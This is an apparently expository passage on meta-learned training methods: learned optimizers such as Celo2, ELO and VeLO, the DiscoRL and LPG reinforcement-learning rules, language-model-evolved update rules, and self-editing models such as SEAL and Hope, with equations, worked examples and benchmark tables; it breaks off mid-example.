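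In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) kept Celo2's architecture and improved its meta-training. They argue that starting every run from random weights spends too much computation on the early steps, which the optimizer soon learns to handle well. Their method, ELO, starts 80% of runs from a saved point in an earlier run, at the step where the loss was lowest before it levelled off or diverged. This made meta-training unstable, so the outer loop first trains Celo2 to imitate Muon, then gradually shifts to training it to minimize loss.

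ELO took less than seven GPU-hours. The resulting optimizer beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion. On ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues did not report results for Muon, an image transformer reached 76.4% accuracy with ELO, 75.9% with the original Celo2 and 74.0% with AdamW. On an older type of image network, the three were within half a percentage point of each other. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than the best hand-designed ones. A better optimizer would be most useful for the largest models, since they use the most computation.

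### Reusing older gradients

A learned optimizer from October 2026 works with the gradients themselves instead of computing a new number for every weight. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, store averages of past gradients over separate periods. The first slot holds the latest gradient, the next averages up to two older ones, the next up to four, and so on. Six slots cover 63 steps and 17 slots cover 131,071. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network chooses one coefficient $\alpha_h$ per stored average $S_h$, and the update is

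$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h .$$

Adam's momentum gives older gradients less weight, in fixed proportions. Here the proportions can change at every step, so an old gradient can have more weight than a recent one.

Meta-training on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each took 0.87 GPU-hours. The resulting optimizer worked on types of model it had never trained, in runs of up to 100,000 steps. Compared with Adam, it lowered the loss of a small BERT language model from 3.81 to 3.46 and that of a small GPT model from 4.27 to 4.25. It also raised average accuracy across nine combinations of graph network and dataset from 73.8% to 76.5%.

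These gains might disappear if Adam were tuned, since it ran with default settings. The time and memory overhead is also high for larger models. On the GPT model, each step took 2.3 times as long as Adam's, and the stored gradients needed 466 megabytes where Adam needed 55, for a 0.4% improvement in the loss.

### When meta-training pays for itself

Let $C$ be the cost of meta-training and $f$ the fraction of computation that the optimizer saves in later training. The cost is repaid once people have used it for training that would otherwise have cost

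$$B = \frac{C}{f}.$$

An optimizer that is four times faster saves 75%, so VeLO would need $4{,}000/0.75 \approx 5{,}333$ TPU-months of such training.

| Saving in later training | VeLO repaid after | Celo2 repaid after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5,333 TPU-months | 6 GPU-hours |
| 10% | 40,000 TPU-months | 45 GPU-hours |
| 1% | 400,000 TPU-months | 450 GPU-hours |
| None | never | never |

If VeLO saves 10% of the compute in each training run, it has to be used on runs that would otherwise occupy 1,000 chips for more than three years before it saves as much compute as its own training used. The whole field could reach that total, but a single laboratory with ordinary needs could not. If VeLO doesn't speed up training on new tasks, as in the re-evaluation, it will never recover that compute, however widely it is used.

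A learned optimizer can make each step slower, so taking fewer steps doesn't always reduce computation. If it needs $k$ times fewer steps and each takes $r$ times as long, the fraction of training time saved is $f = 1 - r/k$. Moudgil and colleagues measured $r = 1.3$ for Celo2 relative to Adam, mostly because of the orthogonalization, so Celo2 has to cut the number of steps by more than 23% to save any time. If it cuts them by 40%, training takes $1.3 \times 0.6 = 0.78$ times as long. That 22% saving makes up for the 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training once Celo2 has replaced about 20 GPU-hours of training with Adam.

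An optimizer that needs no tuning can save compute even if it trains no faster than Adam. A developer who would have trained a model 15 times to find Adam's best learning rate saves 14 runs. VeLO was meant to provide this saving, but Celo2 still needs tuning. One meta-training run for Celo2 takes 4.5 GPU-hours, and finding its design took many runs. Even so, meta-training now takes so little compute that the amount hardly matters compared with whether the resulting optimizer beats Muon.

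### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer is a small network whose weights must be trained, so a learned optimizer could also train those weights in the outer loop. If better optimizers produced still better ones, this would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

The 2020 paper included a first attempt, in which Metz and colleagues used their finished optimizer to train new ones from random weights. It did about as well as tuned Adam for 10,000 outer steps, but after that the new optimizers got worse. During meta-training, the finished optimizer had only trained networks for about 10,000 steps, so this is another failure on longer runs.

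In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) then removed Adam from the process. They gave ten learned optimizers random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and copied the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time it also assigned a different trainer at random. The run took ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

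At first the optimizers made little progress or diverged, because their trainers were no better. After several days they matched Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Progress then sped up because each improvement also made the trainers better, and by the end the optimizers outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

This is the most direct test of a self-improving loop among learned optimizers, and the loop worked. It's less clear how much the loop added, because the paper doesn't compare the run with one in which a fixed optimizer does all the outer training, and ordinary training also often starts slowly and then speeds up. The final result covers only the tasks used in meta-training. People also fixed the network's architecture, the tasks and the selection rules. These choices limit how good the optimizer can become, and a better trainer can reach that limit sooner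 but can't raise it.

Another approach is to stack optimizers. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) tune an optimizer's hyperparameters by gradient descent, then tune the hyperparameters of that process in the same way, and so on. The settings at the top matter less as the stack gets taller. This reduces manual tuning, but every level uses the same hand-written method instead of learning a better one.

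Metz and colleagues tried using VeLO to train other learned optimizers. When it trained a new copy of its own architecture, the loss fell at first but diverged after 500 steps. VeLO could train the simpler optimizer from 2020 without diverging. Within three days, that optimizer matched tuned Adam on more than half of the tasks, but it didn't improve further. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach" because training an optimizer is too unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from. Four years later, ELO's outer loop still used AdamW.

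## DiscoRL: a reinforcement learning rule found by machine

DiscoRL is a method for training a neural network to serve as a reinforcement learning rule. The network sets the targets that an agent's outputs move towards during training. Unlike a learned optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, it leaves that step to Adam. A team at Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). The rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked on games not used in its training.

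A DiscoRL agent carries only the learning rule from one task to the next. It starts each task with random weights and learns over millions of steps, whereas AdA uses its memory to adapt to a new task within minutes.

### What a hand-made rule does

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most reinforcement learning rules train an agent to predict as well as to act. In DQN, a well-known hand-designed rule, the agent estimates $q(s,a)$, the total future reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it moves the estimate towards the target

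$$\hat q = r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose the agent estimates that stepping right is worth 0.2. It steps right, receives no reward, and arrives at a place where it estimates that the best action is worth 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 0.72. If the agent moves its estimate halfway there, the new value is 0.46. The estimate changes before any reward arrives because the target contains a later prediction. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

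Actor-critic rules, such as A2C and PPO, train a separate policy alongside the predictions. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted and less likely if it turned out worse.

In all these rules, people decided what the agent predicts and how to calculate the targets. Other predictions might also help, such as how soon the next large reward will come, but someone would first have to think of them and work out how the policy should use them.

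### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left both decisions to an outer loop. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), trains agents that output a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. An LSTM goes through the agent's recent experience backwards, so that its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards. For each step it produces a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's weights change in the direction

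$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\bigr).$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the chosen action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The second term moves the agent's vector towards its target, and $\alpha_y$ sets how strongly.

The LSTM's inputs are the reward, the discount, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's vectors for the current and next situations. They don't include what the agent observes or which actions are available, so the same rule can train an agent in a maze or a video game.

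Meta-training used only small grid worlds and simple chains of decisions, and LPG beat A2C on most of these tasks. The outer loop had thus used a hand-made policy gradient method to find a rule that outperformed such methods on its training tasks. Oh and colleagues also meta-trained a variant that kept ordinary value estimates and learned only how to change the policy. It did much worse than LPG, so much of the gain came from the freedom to choose what to predict.

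The 30 numbers nevertheless came to resemble value estimates. In a grid world, some of them were high near rewards, and the high values spread to neighbouring squares over time. Agents trained with LPG also learned to play some Atari games fairly well, though people had to choose the agents' hyperparameters.

LPG's success on Atari was surprising because the grid worlds it was trained on are so much simpler. *GROOVE*, a later method described in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), tried to improve such transfer by favouring training grid worlds in which the learned rule falls far behind a reference algorithm. DiscoRL's developers replaced the grid worlds with full video games.

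### What a DiscoRL agent outputs

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs, two of which have no preset meaning:

| Output | Depends on | Meaning | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | Situation | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| $y$ | Situation | None preset | Meta-network |
| $z$ | Situation and action | None preset | Meta-network |
| $q$ | Situation and action | Expected future reward | Hand-written formula |
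| $p$ | Situation and action | Policy at the next step | The agent's own next policy |

The vectors $y$ and $z$ have 600 numbers each. Having both lets the rule invent predictions about a situation as a whole and predictions about the consequences of each action. The loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat z\,\|\,z_\theta)\bigr] + L_{\text{aux}} .$$

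$L_{\text{aux}}$ contains the corresponding terms for $q$ and $p$. Suppose an agent gives each of two actions a probability of 50%, and the meta-network sets targets of 70% and 30%. The policy's part of the loss is then 0.082. Its gradient with respect to the two scores behind the probabilities is −0.2 and 0.2, so a step of gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second.

The meta-network is also an LSTM that works backwards through recent experience. A second recurrent part carries information from one update to the next throughout the agent's training, so the rule can respond to how training has gone so far. The published version has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, a copy of its weights for the software library PyTorch by Asystemoffields. These parameters are random at the start of meta-training, and so are the targets.

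### A gradient through 20 updates

The outer loop has to find out how a change in the meta-network's weights $\omega$ would affect an agent's later reward. It does this with a meta-gradient, the gradient of a learner's later performance with respect to the settings of its learning process. The agent starts from weights $\theta_0$ and makes 20 updates with the current rule. If $J$ is the expected reward after them, the chain rule gives

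$$\nabla_\omega J(\theta_{20}) = \left(\frac{\partial \theta_{20}}{\partial \omega}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_{20}).$$

The last factor shows which changes to the agent's weights would raise its reward. The program estimates it with a standard actor-critic method, using new experience from the updated agent. The other factor measures how the rule's weights affected the agent's weights over the 20 updates.

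This influence builds up over successive updates. For example, if one of the agent's weights moves a tenth of the way to its target at each update, and the rule sets that target one unit higher, the weight is 0.1 higher after one update and about 0.88 higher after 20.

The invented predictions are another reason the meta-gradient must pass through more than one update. When the meta-network changes the target $\hat y$, the agent's next update changes its predictions but hardly affects its policy. The meta-network can use the changed predictions to set a different target for the policy only at a later update, and the reward changes only then. A meta-gradient through one update would therefore contain almost no information about whether a prediction was useful.

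Longer windows take more memory, because the program has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every update. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) points out that this limits LPG, whose full objective would require working backwards through an agent's entire training. DiscoRL's developers reduced memory use by recomputing some results, storing some numbers with lower precision and moving others out of the chips' main memory.

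Twenty updates are still a tiny part of an agent's training, so the outer loop may favour quick gains, as it can with learned optimizers. Hundreds of agents trained in parallel, each in its own environment, and the program averaged over them. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), each agent trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before a new agent with random weights replaced it. The population therefore always included both beginners and experienced agents, and the rule had to work for both.

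### Results on Atari and beyond

Oh and colleagues named each rule after the number of environments used to meta-train it. Disco57 was meta-trained on 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

The score is an interquartile mean of human-normalized scores. For each game, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is a human player's score. If random play earns 100 points and the human earns 1,100, an agent with 13,960 points gets 13.86. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For eight games with scores of 0.2, 0.9, 2, 4, 8, 10, 40 and 150, the interquartile mean is 6 and the ordinary mean is about 27. A few enormous scores can't dominate the result, but an agent could also fail completely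 on almost a quarter of the games without changing it.

Disco57 had also trained on the games that produced this score, so results on other games are better evidence that it learned something general.

Oh and colleagues used the unchanged rule to train agents on several other benchmarks. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Disco57 outperformed published methods, including PPO and MuZero, a DeepMind method that plans ahead. It was competitive on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. On NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, its score would have earned third place in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams, although it did not use the game-specific knowledge that the leading entries used. The rule also worked for agents with far more weights than the agents used in meta-training.

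Disco103 was meta-trained on the Atari games plus ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. It was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, neither of which was in its meta-training. In a separate comparison, results on ProcGen improved steadily as the number of meta-training environments grew.

Finding Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total, which is only as much experience as fully training three agents on each game. It took much more computation than ordinary training, because calculating each meta-gradient requires working backwards through 20 updates. According to Gaspard, finding Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours.

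### Which parts mattered

Oh and colleagues repeated the search without parts of the system and tested the resulting rules on Atari. The rule performed worse without $y$ and $z$, without the value function $q$, or without the prediction $p$ of the next policy. It also performed worse when the agents in meta-training had smaller networks.

Replacing the 57 Atari games with 57 grid-world tasks produced a much weaker rule. Since the number of tasks was the same, the difference must come from their content. Grid worlds apparently pose too few of the problems an agent meets in complex games. This may also explain why LPG, which was trained in toy environments, had fallen well short of the best hand-designed rules on Atari.

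The invented predictions contained information that the policy and value estimates largely lacked. They tracked events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how undecided the agent is about its next action. DiscoRL also developed its own form of bootstrapping. When the researchers altered the predictions for later moments, the meta-network's targets for earlier moments changed too.

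### What people still supplied

The value function is the largest hand-made part of the learned rule. People decided that $q$ should predict discounted future reward and wrote the formula for its target. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes many smaller choices within this part. For example, the agent compresses large values with a fixed function and then represents them by probabilities over 601 points between −300 and 300.

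People also chose Adam, the network architectures, the form of the loss, the outer objective of higher reward, and the environments with their rewards. The meta-network can produce any targets within this framework, but it can't add a planning procedure or a new kind of memory.

DiscoRL got better at learning tasks both within and outside its meta-training, but it did not get better at finding better learning rules. The outer loop used a hand-made actor-critic method throughout, so a better rule did not speed up the search for the next one. To get from Disco57 to Disco103, researchers added environments and ran the search again.

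### Tests under other conditions

DeepMind released Disco103's weights, and by late 2026 others had tested it in settings unlike the original ones. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps on two control tasks and four Atari games. The Atari agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images. The table gives the average score of five agents, with the best result in bold.

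| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | **−82** |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | **188** |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | **9.2** |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | **297** |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | **874** | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | **441** | 389 |

Disco103 trailed DQN on four of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between individual agents. Breakout and Space Invaders were among its meta-training games, so its poor results on them can't be due to unfamiliar games. However, the networks and inputs differed from those in meta-training, training was much shorter, and the learned rules all used a single learning rate. The results show that a rule can lose its advantage when the agents change, but they don't contradict the scores in *Nature*.

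Gaspard used DiscoRL's method to learn a new rule, GREMLIN, without any human-designed games. A program created 16 games from random neural networks. Half of each reward depended on whether the agent's action agreed with a randomly generated strategy, and the other half on a random function of the next state. Gaspard kept only games in which a variant of DQN clearly beat simple patterns of actions.

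After 225 million steps of meta-training, the rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 test games, but it still scored below DQN on the six in the table. Meta-training on random games can evidently improve a rule. However, this was a single run with less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, so it doesn't show how well the approach could work.

Luo tested what Disco103's long-term memory does in Catch, a simple game where the player catches a falling object. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best way to play, but it changes the numbers that enter the rule. Disco103 still learned the game well with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 no longer learned well with rewards smaller than normal. The memory apparently helps the rule adjust to small rewards.

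Another of Luo's experiments shows that comparisons of such rules can mislead when one rule learns from a larger store of old experience. Luo suddenly reversed the controls in Catch. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly faster than Disco103. When DQN had a larger store, most of it from before the change, Disco103 seemed to recover much faster.

### Learning alongside other learners

DiscoRL was meta-trained in single-agent environments, which don't change in response to the agent's learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 with partners that were also learning and compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams.

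In one task, agents had to reach assigned positions together. After short training with Disco103, the team's score had risen by 1.07. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the score was 0.12 lower than when both were untrained. The team's progress depended on what the partner had learned, and the agent had not become better on its own. With eight times as much training, agents trained with Disco103 overtook those trained with MAPPO, both with their own partners and with unfamiliar ones.

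In the cooking game Overcooked, the hand-designed method, MAPPO, had the opposite weakness. Its agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, because they had learned fixed habits that led to collisions. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and collided less than half as often.

Disco103's results also depended on how its partner learned. In a flocking task, it made good progress when the partner learned from their shared experience. When the partner learned from separate experience, Disco103's results were much worse, and they worsened further as the physical forces between the agents grew stronger. A rule from single-agent games can work in a team, but researchers can learn little about the agent's own skill from its team scores unless they also change the partner.

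A rule for such settings could instead come from meta-training with other learners. This makes meta-gradients harder to use, because the calculation has to pass through the opponent's updates as well as the agent's own, and the gradients can become enormous. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid differentiating through learning. Their method, DUOS, adds random noise to the policy changes that the rule proposes. It runs four lifetimes from the same starting policies, then makes a change more likely if the results that followed it beat the average of the other three lifetimes.

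DUOS trained on games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Its agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves. In a tournament across five games, DUOS had the best average score, even though some competitors, unlike DUOS, could see their opponents' policies or parameters.

### Four ways to search for a rule

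Meta-gradients are only one way to find a learning rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several others on the same set of learned components, including LPG, OPEN (an optimizer) and a replacement for part of PPO.

The first option is to train a network with meta-gradients or with evolution strategies, as in VeLO's meta-training. Goldie and colleagues report that in the 2024 paper on temporally-aware algorithms, evolution often produced better rules than meta-gradients.

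A second option is to distil an existing rule into a new network. Distillation uses artificial inputs, so it needs no further experience in the environments. The copy is sometimes better than the original, probably because imperfect copying removes some of the overfitting. Distilling LPG improved its average results on new games. A program can also distil a rule into a short formula, but this failed for rules with more than a few inputs.

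Finally, a language model can propose rules as code, see how well each one works, and propose better ones. Goldie and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini and started it from a hand-designed algorithm. They summarize the trade-offs as follows:

| Method | New experience needed | Meta-training | Ease of understanding the rule | Handling many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
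| Distilling into a network of the same size | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distilling into a smaller network | None | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distilling into a formula | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language-model proposals | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

The language model's proposals for the part of PPO did worst on the training tasks but best on new ones. They stayed close to PPO, which people had already refined to work on many tasks. The proposals for a version of OPEN with many unusual inputs failed badly, and many caused errors. Goldie and colleagues could not try the approach on LPG, because the approach starts from a hand-designed algorithm and none uses predictions without a preset meaning.

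The comparison has limits. Each search ran only once, and the language model's rules had an advantage on new tasks because the researchers tuned those rules' hyperparameters for each task. Language models have also improved a lot since o3-mini.

### Rules that language models evolve as code

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, used newer models and pushed them away from familiar designs. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote complete update rules, then rewrote one part of a rule or combined two rules into a new one. The instructions prohibited actor-critic methods and bootstrapped value targets. (AlphaEvolve applies a similar search to many other kinds of code.)

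Each candidate rule trained agents on five control tasks, five times per task, and the best candidates became parents of the next generation. One search had ten generations. Each generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so the search used roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. GPT-5.2's best rules reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for Claude's.

The two winning rules train a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One of them then trains the policy to imitate the plans. This rule scored 248 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot that was not among the five tasks. PPO, the best hand-designed rule on Swimmer, scored 95. On Walker2d, a walking robot, the imitating rule scored 1,604, while the hand-designed rule SAC scored 4,595.

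These figures somewhat overstate the evolved rules' performance, because they come from the best point in each training run, after tuning for each task, and agents often lost part of their skill before the run ended. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms. When they added a value estimate to the planning rule, its results varied less from run to run, but its best scores fell. In DiscoRL, removing the value function made the rule worse, so whether a component helps depends on the rest of the rule.

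A search on only five tasks can easily overfit to them. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built DiscoGen to reveal such overfitting. It generates billions of small research problems, such as writing a loss function for reinforcement learning agents. A language agent develops an algorithm on some datasets, and DiscoGen scores the algorithm on others the agent has not seen. The algorithms often did worse on the unseen datasets.

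DiscoGen can also help improve the agent that searches for algorithms. In a first experiment, the researchers automatically tuned the agent's prompt on different numbers of problems. Prompts tuned on a wider range of problems led to better algorithms, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had left out.

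## SEAL and Hope: models that write their own updates

SEAL and Hope are ways for a language model to change its own weights in response to new information. With SEAL, the model writes a text about the new information, and a program fine-tunes the model on that text. Hope is a type of network that computes and applies changes to its own weights as it processes text. In both, the network that produces the updates is also the one that changes, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network trains a separate agent.

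### How SEAL works

Fine-tuning a language model on a single passage teaches it very little. At MIT, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, using short passages from Wikipedia. After fine-tuning on a passage, the model answered 33.5% of questions about it without seeing the text, compared with 32.7% before. Text derived from the passage, such as a list of its implications, makes better training material. SEAL trains the model to write such text:

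1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. This list is the self-edit.
2. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the passage and the self-edit, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program scores the self-edit by these answers and discards the copy.
5. After scoring several self-edits for each of many passages, the program fine-tunes the original model on the best ones, so that it writes more like them.

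The inner loop fine-tunes the copy, and the outer loop fine-tunes the model that writes the self-edits. As in MAML, meta-training uses the adapted weights only to compute a score. After meta-training, a user can keep the weights that a self-edit produces.

The reward for a self-edit (SE) is

$$r(\text{SE}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's answers,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

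With $N$ passages $C_i$ and $M$ self-edits for each, the gradient for the outer loop is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{SE}_{ij}\mid C_i).$$

A self-edit with a reward of 0 adds nothing to this sum, so the program can do reinforcement learning by sampling self-edits, keeping the successful ones and fine-tuning on them. Zweiger and colleagues chose this method, called ReST-EM, because training was unstable with more elaborate ones such as PPO. For the passages, they used a stricter rule than the formula's and kept only the best of five self-edits.

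### Results on new passages

The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages each. The model then answered 974 questions about 200 other passages, and the table shows how many it got right with each kind of fine-tuning text. In the last column, the model had to learn all 200 passages at once.

| Text used for fine-tuning | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
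| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Simply asking the model for implications accounts for 6.2 of the 13.5 points between 33.5% and 47.0%, and the outer loop accounts for the other 7.3. The trained model also wrote slightly better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did.

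Changing the instruction can improve accuracy as much as the outer loop does. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, accuracy was 49.4%, above the trained model's 47.0%. The outer loop then raised it to 55.6%, with nearly all of that gain coming in the first round. Across five instructions, two rounds of the outer loop added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

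### Choosing hyperparameters for ARC puzzles

A second test used ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For each puzzle, a model with one billion weights wrote a self-edit that listed settings for fine-tuning: the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, which tokens count towards the loss, and how to make extra examples, for instance by rotating the grids.

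After training on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight others. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before outer-loop training. Without fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. With settings designed by people, it solved all eight, partly because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that it could solve with well-chosen settings. One human configuration worked for every puzzle, so SEAL may have learned a single good configuration instead of how to adapt the settings to each puzzle. The test shows that a model can learn to set its own hyperparameters, but the sample was very small and easy.

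### Cost and forgetting

Scoring a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune and test a whole model. In the passage experiment, each round required 750 runs (50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, each tested three times), which took about six hours on two H100 chips. The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is in its context.

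SEAL is also prone to catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment, the model learned eight passages one after another and kept each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. The reward did not penalize forgetting, so the outer loop did not train the model to avoid it.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, September 2026) describes a method that might help with this. A frozen copy of the model generates new inputs from a few old examples and records its answers. When an update to the weights would change those answers, the method shrinks the conflicting part of the update. In tests with five language models, it reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, especially when few old examples were available.

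### Letting the model design its own templates

In SEAL, people write the template that specifies what kind of text the model should produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model choose the template and the main hyperparameters. They note that most systems that use language models to search for better solutions, such as AlphaEvolve, keep the model's weights frozen.

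In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates and used them to write training text for 50 passages. The outer loop then trained it to produce more templates and texts like the most successful ones. In one version, the model also received a record of the two best and two worst templates so far. This record initially contained four of SEAL's own templates. The table gives accuracy on 200 other passages.

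| Rounds completed | Human template: implications | Human template: rewriting | Model's templates | Model's templates, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's best result was 45.1%, while the human rewriting template reached 50.3% before any training. The 4.4% at the start came from a learning rate so high that it badly damaged the model. Once the record included similar failures, the model chose lower rates.

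The templates soon became almost identical. With the record, the average similarity between the five templates of a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and they settled on a mixture of the two best human templates. Without it, the model kept generating templates that called for metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which are a poor way to teach facts. Cheong and colleagues explain that a template with a small early lead dominates the data for the next round of fine-tuning, which makes the model generate it even more often. They suggest rewarding templates for being new as well as effective.

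The outer loop also lowered the human rewriting template's score from 50.3% to 40.7%, although it had raised that template's score in the original study. Cheong and colleagues used a different model, left the original passage out of the training text and reused hyperparameters tuned for the older model. Any of these differences could explain the decline. The result still shows that SEAL's outer loop can make a model worse at writing its own training text when the set-up changes.

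### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In the early 1990s Schmidhuber proposed a recurrent network that could read and change all its own weights, including those that determine how it changes them. Such self-referential networks don't need a separate fine-tuning program.

Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, writes that experiments have not realized this vision. Yom blames the use of gradients, which become enormous or vanish over long periods, as they do in the long unrolls of learned optimizers. Yom proposes making random variations of a self-modifying network, running each for a long time and continuing from the best.

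The mechanism does work over shorter periods. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a matrix that modifies itself with every input. Each time, it computes an output, along with a key, a query and learning rates that it uses for the update. The update follows the delta rule, which compares the value the matrix currently returns for a key with a new value and corrects the difference.

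The outer loop trains only the initial matrix. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that this matrix encodes the first version of the self-modification algorithm, which the network can then change. Irie and colleagues' network was competitive at few-shot learning and at reinforcement learning in procedurally generated games. In principle it could also get better at modifying itself, but these tests measured only how well it learned the tasks.

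### How Hope updates itself

Google researchers present Hope in *Nested Learning*. The model combines a self-modifying part with memory blocks that change at different speeds.

The self-modifying part has five memories. One stores content, and the others produce the key $k_t$, the value $v_t$, the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the retention $\alpha_t$ for each token $t$. In Hope, the memories are small two-layer networks, but the update is easier to follow when each is a single matrix $M$, the version that Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, use:

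$$M \leftarrow M\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) - \eta_t\,(Mk_t - Mv_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The first term keeps a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old memory and removes a little more of what it stored for this key. The second term moves the memory's response to the key, $Mk_t$, towards a target, $Mv_t$, which the memory itself produces. All five memories change this way, including the ones that set the learning rate and the retention, so the network changes how it learns as well as what it stores.

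For example, let each memory be a single number, with a key of 1, a value of 4, a learning rate of 0.1 and a retention of 0.9. A memory of 0.5 then has a target of 2, and its new value is

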